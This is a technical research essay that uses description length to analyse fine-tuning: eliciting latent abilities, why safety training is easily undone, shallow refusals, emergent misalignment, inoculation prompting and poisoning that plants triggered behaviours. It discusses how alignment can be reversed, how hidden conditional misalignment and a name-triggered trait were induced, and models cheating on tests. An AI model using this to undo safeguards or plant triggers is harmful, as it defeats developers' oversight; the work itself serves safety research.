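A label can therefore provide more than its share by luck, but not on average. The average information a label gives about the rule, called their mutual information, cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Donoway and colleagues wrongly state that the mutual information can be as large as log₂ m even if the label has little entropy. An experimenter can deliberately pick an unusually informative example, but the choice then adds information of its own, up to 10 bits for picking the best of 1,024 candidates.

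If a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by only πΔ. For example, saving 2.5 bits on 1% of inputs lowers the average by 0.025 bits. This small change matters when the rare behaviour is the dangerous one.

The training examples must also come from the same source as the test examples. Suppose the fast run used only inputs from that 1%, and the test covers all inputs. The model's loss on the other 99% is still 3 bits, so its average test loss is 2.975 bits. EDL is then 62.5 − 297.5 = −235 bits, even though the model has learned its rule and forgotten nothing.

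**Many things to learn.** The next model describes a task made up of K separate concepts, such as the words of a foreign language. Each example shows one concept at random, and seeing a concept once saves Δ bits whenever it comes up again. After n examples, the expected fraction of concepts not yet seen is about e^(−n/K). Alice has paid the extra Δ bits once for each concept seen, and the final model will still pay them on the unseen fraction of new examples. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives

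EDL ≈ KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

For 100 concepts worth 5 bits each, this gives the following figures:

| Examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 179 | 267 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |

EDL per example rises at first, because a model that knows few of the concepts can apply little of what it has learned to new examples. It peaks at about 1.79K examples and then falls, since further examples mostly repeat what the model knows. Donoway and colleagues treat the initial rise as a sign of teaching. In elicitation, they expect EDL per example to fall from the start as the dataset grows. In the fast run, it would fall from 0.125 bits with 100 examples to 0.0125 bits with 1,000.

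The formula does not separate the two cases quite so cleanly. A task with only two or three concepts also has a rise, but the rise ends after about five examples, so an experimenter whose smallest dataset has 50 would see only the fall. Strictly speaking, the shape of the curve shows how many separate things the model had to learn, which will be few if the model already has most of the ability.

Fine-tuning data often require a fixed form of answer, such as "The answer is 12". A model learns the form quickly, whether or not it can do the sums. If encoding the form takes 20 extra bits per reply for the first five examples, it adds 100 bits to EDL, eight times as much as the ability adds in the fast run. Learning the form can also make teaching look like elicitation early on, because EDL per example may fall once the model has learned the form and rise again only when it starts to learn the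 task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the code length of the answer, or teaching the form beforehand.

That advice suits arithmetic better than alignment training. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, alignment training may mostly change the form of a model's answers. When a chat model refuses a request, its choice of opening words is the behaviour the developer wanted to train, so leaving out the form could remove the effect under study.

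### The experiments

In *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), Donoway and colleagues apply EDL to Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. As the amount of data increased, EDL per token fell steadily in the cases identified as elicitation but rose at first in those identified as teaching. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero.

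These patterns alone would not show that EDL detects latent ability, since we can't directly check which abilities a pre-trained model has. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the model had the ability because they had taught it. They first trained a model on a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a task that needed it. EDL correctly reflected the added skill, with the task's signature changing from teaching to elicitation and the information thresholds falling by a factor of 10 to 100.

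In the same work, adapters did markedly worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeded a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. This fits earlier evidence from *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training very few parameters can draw out an ability.

Limited storage might explain the threshold for teaching, but it doesn't explain the threshold for elicitation well. Tan and colleagues used random sequences to measure how much LoRA adapters can store, and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model and 2.0 to 2.5 for rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5. An adapter with a million parameters could therefore hold about two million bits, yet in elicitation it would fall behind at an EDL of 10,000 to 100,000.

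Part of the remaining space may go to details of the training examples, which EDL does not count. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, either with demonstrations or with GRPO, a form of reward training. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained on demonstrations stored about three times as much information specific to the examples as the one trained with GRPO. It also stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets planted in the data. The GRPO adapter stored none of them, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so was never rewarded for one.

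The same measurements make a universal threshold unlikely. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters of nearly equal size stored 2.27 bits per parameter in the MLP layers and 0.53 in the attention layers. Donoway and colleagues regard the values of their thresholds, and the reason for them, as open questions.

### Twenty-nine worked solutions

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 reasoning traces, which are long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, was enough for the version of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 32 billion weights to recover substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved little or got worse. The larger model's advantage probably lies in what it already contained rather than in having more weights to train, because a rank-1 adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also produced large gains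 in it.

Twenty-nine examples can contain many bits. If each trace has 5,000 tokens and compresses to 1 bit per token, the set contains 145,000 bits, over thirty times the length of the 4,358-bit program that got Olmo3-32B to solve 72% of grade-school problems. This is still far too little to teach mathematics from nothing, so the larger model must already have had most of what it needed. Some of that latent ability may have come from earlier post-training, since the model was instruction-tuned.

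The smaller models show that any measure based on loss can mislead. Their loss on held-out traces fell, so they had learned something about predicting such text, perhaps its style, but they did not reason better. EDL would count that drop in loss as generalisable information. A researcher who looked only at code length could conclude that training had drawn out or taught an ability when it had done neither.

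### How far the number can be trusted

Like any prequential code length, EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. Suppose the developer repeats the fast run with a learning rate so low that the loss stays at 3 bits for 50 examples instead of five. EDL is then 50 × 2.5 = 125 bits, the same as for the slow run, even though the model's latent ability has not changed. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing models, but the same settings may still work well for one model and badly for another.

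Training for too long distorts the figure in the other direction. If the developer keeps training the fast run's model on the same 100 labels until it overfits and its test loss rises from 0.5 bits to 1, EDL becomes 62.5 − 100 = −37.5 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL cannot be negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Real training does not always meet this condition, which is one reason to stop when the test loss is lowest.

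Small values are also hard to measure. If the code length of individual labels varies by about 1 bit, the total for 100 labels varies by about 10 bits, nearly as much as the 12.5 bits expected from the fast run. An error of 0.05 bits in the test loss shifts the result by another 5 bits. Repeating the run with different data samples reduces the uncertainty, which Donoway and colleagues advise reporting.

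Even an exact EDL would not prove that an ability was latent. In a task where every question asks how one particular coin toss landed yesterday, a model that gives heads and tails equal probability needs 1 bit to encode the first label and none for the later ones. EDL is 1 bit, EDL per example falls from the start, and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Both signatures indicate elicitation, but the result cannot have been in the model before training. A small EDL is evidence of a latent ability only if the ability would take many bits to describe without the model. This condition is plausible but untested for arithmetic and translation, and it is false for a habit such as refusing every dangerous question.

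## Does compression explain why alignment training is easily undone?

A little further training, sometimes even on harmless data, can weaken a chat model's safety behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to pre-training using far more text than alignment training. They argue that a model, viewed as a compressor, therefore retains its fit to the pre-training text at the expense of its fit to the alignment data when anything disturbs it. They call this tendency to return towards the pre-training distribution elasticity. They define a model as elastic if a simple operation, using much less data than the alignment training did, brings it close to its state before alignment.

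### The theorem

Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a token tree. For simplicity, they assume only two tokens, 0 and 1. Each reply is a path down from the root, and the weight of a node is the fraction of replies that pass through it. Suppose a dataset contains the reply 00 twice, 01 once and 1 once. The node for an opening 0 has weight 3/4, and the nodes below it, 00 and 01, have weights 1/2 and 1/4.

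A finite model can't learn a tree of unlimited depth, so they keep only the top d layers and assume that larger models can keep more. They encode replies longer than d tokens in pieces. They then treat each complete path as one symbol and apply Huffman coding, a standard method that gives common symbols shorter codewords. In the example, 00 gets a one-bit codeword and the other two replies get two-bit codewords, for an average of 1.5 bits.

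Training on several datasets gives a combined tree, whose weights are averages over the datasets in proportion to their sizes:

p(x) = [N_pre · p_pre(x) + N_align · p_align(x) + N_new · p_new(x)] / (N_pre + N_align + N_new)

N_pre, N_align and N_new are the amounts of pre-training data, alignment data and further data. The compression rate of one dataset is the number of bits needed to encode it with the code for the combined tree, relative to its original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues subtract log M, the code length if all M paths in the pruned tree were equally likely:

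normalised rate = rate − log M

A lower value means better compression. An early version of the paper reversed the subtraction, so a lower value meant worse compression, although the text described lower as better. That version also had the rates for both datasets rising, but in the corrected theorem they move in opposite directions.

Let k = N_pre / N_align, which is very large, and l = N_new / N_align, which is very small. As l grows, the rate for the pre-training data falls and the rate for the alignment data rises, about k times as fast:

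d(alignment rate)/dl ≈ −k · d(pre-training rate)/dl

The change is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring further, and the amount of data corresponds to a spring's stiffness.

A small example gives the same ratio. Suppose that in one context the pre-training data contain a million replies of one kind, and the alignment data contain a thousand of another. The combined tree gives the aligned reply a probability of 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%, so encoding that reply takes about 10 bits. Adding 100 more replies of the pre-training kind raises the code length of the aligned reply by 0.000144 bits and lowers that of the other reply by a thousandth as much.

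### Fine-tuning is not joint compression

In this example, the aligned reply had a probability of only 0.1% before anything disturbed the model. A compressor that predicts from the counts would never have become aligned, so it would have no alignment to lose. By contrast, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Alignment training comes after pre-training and can override a much larger amount of earlier data.

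A joint compressor could produce aligned replies if it could distinguish chats from other text, for example by the markers that chat models use to separate turns. If no pre-training text contains those markers, the thousand aligned replies are the only ones in that context, and the combined tree gives them nearly all the probability. But then the million replies elsewhere have no effect on the probabilities in a chat. Real networks use the same weights in many contexts, so those replies probably have some effect, though less than if the network couldn't distinguish chats from other text. The token tree can't represent this sharing of weights.

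The inverse proportionality itself follows from the assumption of joint training. A joint compressor minimises the total

N_pre · (pre-training rate) + N_align · (alignment rate)

At the minimum, a tiny change to the code leaves this total almost unchanged, so a gain on one dataset must balance a loss on the other. If there is a thousand times as much pre-training data, its rate changes by a thousandth as much as the other dataset's. This result requires the model to be at the joint minimum, but it doesn't require the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution that Ji and colleagues assume for the probabilities in the tree.

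If a developer trains a model on the alignment data until the loss stops falling, the model ends at a minimum of the alignment loss alone, where a tiny change to the weights in any direction barely affects that loss. Developers usually stop earlier, so this picture is idealised, but it correctly puts alignment training after pretraining and gives no reason to expect alignment to be lost first.

Whether each rate rises or falls depends on what the new data contain. One version of the proof treats the pre-training, alignment and new data as independent. Under that assumption, the changes have the opposite signs to those in the theorem, and the alignment data compress slightly better as new data arrive. The new data raise the probability of some replies that pre-training had made rare, and the alignment data contain some of these replies. The proof doesn't show this because it drops a term as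 large as the final result. The version on the Peking University project page instead assumes that the pre-training data have three equal parts, with the alignment data resembling one and the new data resembling another. The theorem's signs are then correct, but only because the new data resemble part of the pre-training data.

### Resistance and rebound

The experimental results could still be right even if the theorem is a poor model of fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues looked for two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that moving a model away from its original distribution is harder than moving it back. Rebound means that a more deeply aligned model returns to that distribution faster.

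To measure resistance, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained an earlier snapshot on replies generated by a later one (forward alignment) and a later snapshot on replies generated by an earlier one (inverse alignment). With Llama 2 7B and Alpaca, a set of instruction-following examples, the loss was 0.2018 for forward alignment and 0.1589 for inverse alignment. With Llama 3 8B and safety data, the losses were 0.2156 and 0.2097. Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the gap was only 0.0002.

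The two directions use different texts, some easier to predict than others, so a lower loss need not mean an easier change. KL divergence corrects for this, and in a further test on Llama 2 7B it also favoured the reverse direction, for example by 0.28 to 0.46. The more serious problem is that even the earliest snapshot had already undergone some fine-tuning. The later snapshots developed from it, and a model may easily return to a recent state, whatever happened in pre-training.

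To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples (either favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first but lower after the negative training. The effect also appeared with four preference-based training methods, including reinforcement learning.

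They also measured how much harmful data it took to bring the KL divergence from the base model down to nearly zero. Llama's divergence was 0.21 after training on 1,000 safe examples and 0.27 after 10,000, yet the model trained on 10,000 took 24% less harmful data to bring back. For Gemma, it took 35% less.

These figures don't fit the comparison to a spring well. A model that starts at 0.27 has to pass 0.21 on its way back. If distance from the base model determined the speed of return, the model would need as much data from that point as one that started at 0.21, and so more in total. Something besides distance must differ between the two models. A model trained on 10,000 safe answers may have learned more about the format and topics of the dialogues, which the harmful examples share. It would then have less to learn from the harmful data, especially if opposite characters have similar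 descriptions.

Ji and colleagues reversed the experiment by training models on negative reviews first and then on positive ones. The models with more negative training ended up more positive, which is consistent with either explanation.

Rebound was also stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same trend with more pre-training, across versions saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The theorem predicts stronger elasticity with more pre-training data. But larger models and those with more pre-training may learn faster from any new examples, and the experiments did not measure how fast each model learned something unrelated to its earlier fine-tuning.

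A model whose behaviour has returned to its starting point may still differ from the original model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports on models that were trained on positive film reviews and then trained in reverse until their scores matched the baseline. The base model gave the positive reviews an average log probability of −3.000 per token. After the reverse training, the average was −2.893 for a model that had received 128 steps of positive training and −2.874 for one that had received 1,024. If these are natural logarithms, the two models needed 0.15 to 0.18 fewer bits per token than the base model to encode the reviews. Elasticity allows for such remaining differences, but a pull towards the pre-training distribution doesn't explain why they are larger after longer positive training.

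### A test with neutral data

In the rebound experiments, the second round of training worked directly against the first, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from a pull towards pre-training. Training on data unrelated to safety is a cleaner test of that pull.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes such a test on four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of text, then on another 50 billion in a stage called midtraining, and varied only the material about AI systems. All four then received the same post-training, on over two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of ranked replies. The researchers measured misalignment by describing situations to the models and offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

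The first draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that two of the models, after training on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions, made misaligned choices as often as they had before post-training. The draft called this the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data. The researchers later wrote in a footnote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves", because the effect disappeared when they repeated the test with 728 million tokens and a slightly different mix of data.

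This result is limited because the models were small by current standards, the researchers lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds, and post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it acts on its own. Still, if data volume created a general pull towards pre-training, that pull should have had plenty of opportunity to appear during 728 million tokens of unrelated training.

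### When a short edit is short to reverse

Kolmogorov complexity suggests a simpler reason why alignment may be easy to undo, which doesn't involve the amount of pre-training data. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved that describing two objects takes about the same number of bits in either order:

K(x) + K(y | x) ≈ K(y) + K(x | y)

This is called the symmetry of information. The error grows only with the logarithm of the lengths, so it is negligible for objects as large as language models. Rearranging gives

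K(x | y) − K(y | x) ≈ K(x) − K(y)

If x is the base model and y is the aligned model, K(y | x) is the length of the edit that alignment training made, and K(x | y) is the length of the edit that reverses it. The two lengths are about equal if the models are equally complex. In the earlier textbook example, restoring the old letters also takes about 500 bits.

An edit and its reversal differ in length when the edit adds or destroys information. Suppose training stores a random file of a million bits in unused space in the weights. Describing that edit takes a million bits, but the instruction to erase the file is short. If training instead erases a million random bits that the base model contained, the edit is short and the reversal takes a million bits. So a short edit has a long reversal only if the aligned model has lost a lot of information that the base model had.

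In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small networks with known abilities, then pruned parts of the networks and probed their internal activity to see what fine-tuning had removed. Fine-tuning rarely destroyed an old ability. It usually added a small set of changes, which they call a wrapper, that made the ability appear lost. A few steps of further training on a related task brought it back. If alignment training works in the same way, most of the information in the base model survives in the aligned one, and the change that undoes alignment has a short description.

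Symmetry of information applies equally in both directions, so it doesn't favour the pre-training distribution. If a short edit makes a model harmful without destroying much information, another short edit can repair it. The reversed experiment by Ji and colleagues is consistent with this. Their definition of elasticity also requires the reversal to use much less data than the alignment training. That can happen without any pull towards the pre-training distribution if the alignment data are repetitive, since ten thousand refusals may contain little more information about when to refuse than the first thousand.

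The equation also doesn't measure how much training a reversal takes. Gradient descent may need a great deal of data to find even a short edit. But a model can become harmful without returning to the base model's exact weights, so the task complexity of harmful behaviour, starting from the aligned model, may be lower than K(x | y).

### The first few tokens

Much of the safety behaviour in existing models depends on how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which produced harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of them. When they made each reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The chat versions had rates of 0% and 2.1% without a forced opening. Alignment training could therefore make a base model look safe just by making such an opening more probable.

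Such a change may take only a few bits of divergence, but it determines the content of the hundreds of tokens that follow. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence between chat and base models on harmful replies was concentrated in the first few tokens, in line with the measurements by Lin and by Chen described earlier. Further into a harmful reply, the chat model's predictions were much like the base model's. A reply that doesn't open with a refusal is therefore likely to continue harmfully.

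They attribute this to the training data. People who write demonstrations rarely write a reply that begins by helping with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a dangerous opening, so it is rarely penalized for what follows one. Further training that weakened the refusals changed the probabilities of the first tokens most.

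Unlike the theorem about dataset sizes, this explanation implies that developers can make safety training more durable by changing where in a reply it acts. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples of replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made the model differ from the base model at later tokens too, and it often resisted common attacks better. They also designed a fine-tuning objective that limits changes to the first tokens' probabilities, which reduced the damage from later harmful training. Neither method changes the ratio of pre-training data to alignment data much, so that ratio can't be the whole explanation.

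The first tokens of a response matter most for refusals, which are only one part of alignment. They do not show whether a model will misreport its own work or take a harmful action after fifty harmless ones.

### Putting alignment into pre-training

If post-training is fragile, developers can also try to change the model it starts from. In the first draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, a base model trained on ordinary data made misaligned choices in 41% of the test situations. The rate was 4% for a model whose training data had most text about AI removed and 500 million tokens of synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs added. The rate also fell on questions from a textbook kept out of the synthetic documents. Post-training narrowed the gap between the models but didn't close it. In the later version of the paper, the benefit remained after the 728 million tokens of unrelated training.

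The synthetic documents affected the model's behaviour even though they made up less than 0.1% of the text in pre-training and midtraining. They were a large share of the training text about how an AI behaves, which suggests that the number of examples in a relevant context matters much more than the total size of the corpus.

Other researchers still build on the elasticity account. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies it to individual training examples and uses their gradients to choose fine-tuning data that preserve safety. This approach could work even if the theorem is wrong, because some examples may weaken refusals more than others for reasons unrelated to the size of the pre-training corpus.

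A model's ordinary replies aren't enough to show whether any of these methods has produced durable alignment. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models pre-trained on a "balanced" or an "imbalanced" curriculum, after fine-tuning on purely aligned examples. The loss followed a similar course in both, and both almost stopped producing misaligned text unprompted. But given prompts designed to elicit misaligned completions, the models from the balanced curriculum assigned those completions a higher probability than the models from the imbalanced one did.

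## When several changes fit the training data, does the model learn the shortest?

Fine-tuning examples rarely determine how a model should behave on other inputs. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, and either change would produce the same answers to the training questions. The minimum description length principle predicts that the model will learn the change with the shortest total description, if gradient descent favours short changes. Because the description can use anything the pre-trained model contains, a broad change may have a shorter description than a narrow one.

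### A general change and a limited rule

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on bad medical advice. Suppose also that, given the original model, the general change "be a harmful adviser" takes 10 bits to describe. The limited rule "give harmful advice when the user asks for medical advice, and otherwise stay the same" takes 40, because it has to specify where the harm stops. Both changes give the training replies the same probabilities, so more examples of the same kind won't favor either one. The general change is 30 bits shorter, so the simplicity prior gives it about a billion times as much weight.

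The developer then adds ordinary examples, in which the assistant answers everyday questions well. The limited rule predicts these as well as the original model did, but the general change wastes 0.5 bits on each. After n ordinary examples, and leaving out the bits that both spend, the totals are

general change: 10 + 0.5n

limited rule: 40

The totals are equal at n = 60, and after that the limited rule has the smaller total. The switch is abrupt, with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the general change after 40 ordinary examples and 1,024 to 1 against it after 80. The number of bad examples doesn't enter the calculation, so the result depends on the number of ordinary examples, not their share of the data.

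### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

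The control experiment in "Emergent Misalignment" used the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. One possible explanation, based on description length, is that an obliging assistant writes insecure code when a teacher requests it, so the original model already gives such replies a fair probability, and changing its character would save few bits.

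The standard questions missed some of the misalignment that remained after training on the teaching version. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on that version and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they wrapped the questions in a similar teaching request, the rate rose to 7.1%. For GPT-4o it was only 0.3%. In the smaller model that Nadaf studied, there was no visible difference between training on the insecure code and training on the teaching version. After training on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

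Description length did not predict emergent misalignment, because nobody had measured the description lengths of the narrow and general changes beforehand. After seeing the result, anyone can say that the general change must have had the shorter description. Evidence about how easily a model reaches each solution is more useful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues as showing that fine-tuning reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

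Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. No run behaved clearly better on other topics with an equal or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This agrees with the prediction, but changing the schedule is a weak way to search for a narrow solution. They also used the original model's internal activity on each test question to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. This activity accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, so the starting model partly determines where the misalignment spreads.

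### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

If the general change is short to describe because the model already contains a harmful character, that character should be detectable before any harmful training. Nadaf searched for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model, by giving the model identical replies after two introductions, one presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The two introductions produced different activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes text), and the differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects.

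Nadaf then removed these few directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them from the gradient, so that the weights could not change along them, left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Fine-tuning can apparently change other weights so that the model uses the harmful character already present in those directions.

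The result supports the claim that a short change can point to an existing structure, but it does not confirm that two rules compete. If the general change were blocked, the model in the worked example would use the limited rule instead and still give bad advice in the training domain. Nadaf's model stopped giving bad advice even in that domain, and its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Perhaps the limited rule also relies on the model's idea of a harmful adviser, so that removing the idea makes both changes longer to describe. The study covers only one model, which had already had alignment training, so the directions may not come from pre-training.

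Four limited rules would take 160 bits to describe, while one general change would still take 10, so spreading the same amount of harmful data over four subjects should favour the general change. Nadaf found that training on data spread this way raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging four separately trained adapters did. This difference was about a tenth of the total increase. It reversed when the measure also subtracted the log probability of aligned answers, and the rates of misaligned answers were too noisy to show whether the prediction held.

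### What ordinary examples remove

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. The worked example predicts that a small share of ordinary data can be enough. But when a system prompt asked the model to format its answer as a Python string, the misalignment rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. With that prompt, the misalignment still extended to questions unrelated to programming.

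Adding a third change to the worked example can produce this pattern. Suppose "be a harmful adviser whenever medicine comes up" takes 25 bits to describe. Ordinary examples that never mention medicine need no extra bits under this rule, so after 30 of them its total is lower than the general change's. Its total then stays 15 bits below the limited rule's, however many more of these examples the developer adds. Only examples in which the user mentions medicine, asks about something else and gets a good answer add extra bits. Each adds 0.5, so 30 of them would make the two rules' totals equal.

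Mai and Kaczér (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *ContextLift*, fine-tuning a Qwen model with seven billion weights on bad security, legal or medical advice. Mixing in ordinary requests with good answers cut misalignment on the standard questions from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. Adding one sentence about the user's situation in the training domain to the question brought much of it back. They then replaced half of the ordinary examples with copies of the other half, and added a sentence about a user's situation to some of the copies. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the test question included a sentence from the training domain.

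| Added examples | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, no copies | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Copies with nothing added | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Copies with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Copies with a sentence from the harmful dataset | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Repeating ordinary examples didn't help, but adding examples that included the domain's context eliminated most of the effect. The models still gave bad advice in at least 92.9% of answers to questions from their training domain, so they had learned something close to the limited rule. These results fit the extended example well. The third row fits it less well, because a rule that depends on medical context would waste no bits on sentences about everyday life. Mai and Kaczér describe the effect as a spurious correlation, in which the model relies on the context because the context is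 the simplest feature that separates bad answers from good ones. Their explanation leads to the same predictions without counting bits.

Another experiment contradicts the worked example more directly. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on harmful medical advice alone, with no ordinary examples. Every prompt asked the model to put its reply between start and end tags. The models should have learned the general change, because there was no ordinary data to count against it. But they gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of test questions that included the request for tags and to at most 1.0% of those that didn't. Adding good medical advice hardly changed the figures. The separation was weaker with financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers to 21.25% to 40% of questions with the request and 6.25%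 to 16.25% without it. A rule tied to the tags may have had a short description for these models, but the theory gave no way to know that in advance.

Researchers also disagree about whether mixing in benign data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the tests, because longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate. No single property of the benign data explained the differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for the broad generalisation "contested" and cites evidence that the rate also changes when a different judge scores the same answers. Small differences between studies are therefore poor evidence for any theory.

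### Leaving less to encode

Inoculation prompting trains the model on prompts that include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The instruction makes the bad replies more probable before training starts, so a change to the model saves fewer bits in describing them. Suppose a general change takes 10 bits to describe and would save 2 bits on each of 100 bad replies, or 200 bits in total. If an instruction to give bad advice reduces the possible saving to 0.05 bits per reply, the change saves only 5 bits, which is less than the 10 bits needed to describe it.

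In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but continued to answer in English. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect.

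Another of their experiments tests the explanation more directly. They first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish replies in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob." The prompt inoculated the model against Spanish, which it had not done before the model learned about Bob. The same prompt now made Spanish less surprising. The effect was weaker for a character called Alice, whom the model had learned to associate with capitals.

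If this account is right, prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training should suppress it better afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found this correlation in four of five cases, with values from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the model cheat on programming tests before training, but several still suppressed cheating afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out the trait in experiments on emergent misalignment, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.

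These exceptions aren't decisive, because counting how often a model shows a trait is a crude measure of code length. An instruction that raises a bad reply's probability from one in a billion to one in ten thousand shortens that reply's code by nearly 17 bits, but a researcher who draws a hundred samples will probably see no difference. Dubiński and colleagues come closer to the right measurement. They used an inoculation prompt while training two models on false answers to trivia questions, and varied how improbable the answers were for the model being trained. Misalignment under related prompts increased with the code length of the training data.

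The size of the dataset is a harder problem for the account. If the general change still saves 0.05 bits per example, it saves 300 bits over 6,000 examples, which is again more than it takes to describe the change. Either a successful instruction removes almost all of the possible saving, or the model learns the rest as a rule tied to the instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues found signs of such a rule. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that give the assistant Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every prompt. Without the instruction, seven of the ten copies called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the nine copies in which inoculation had worked called themselves Hitler in nearly all their answers. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases.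 The theory can accommodate this result by supposing that the model learned a crude rule, but it would not have predicted it.

### Poison that needs clean data

In the worked example, ordinary examples replace a general change with a limited one. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that they can also produce a behaviour that does not appear without them. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote them. A copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never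 answered anyone else in German.

The effect also appears in data that show the trait more openly. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on 600 obsolete bird names given to Michael, and at most 10% of its answers to him sounded like the 19th century. Adding 20,000 current bird names given to other users raised that share to 71.9%. In a test where the model trained on examples of cheating under an inoculation prompt, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed near that of the untrained model.

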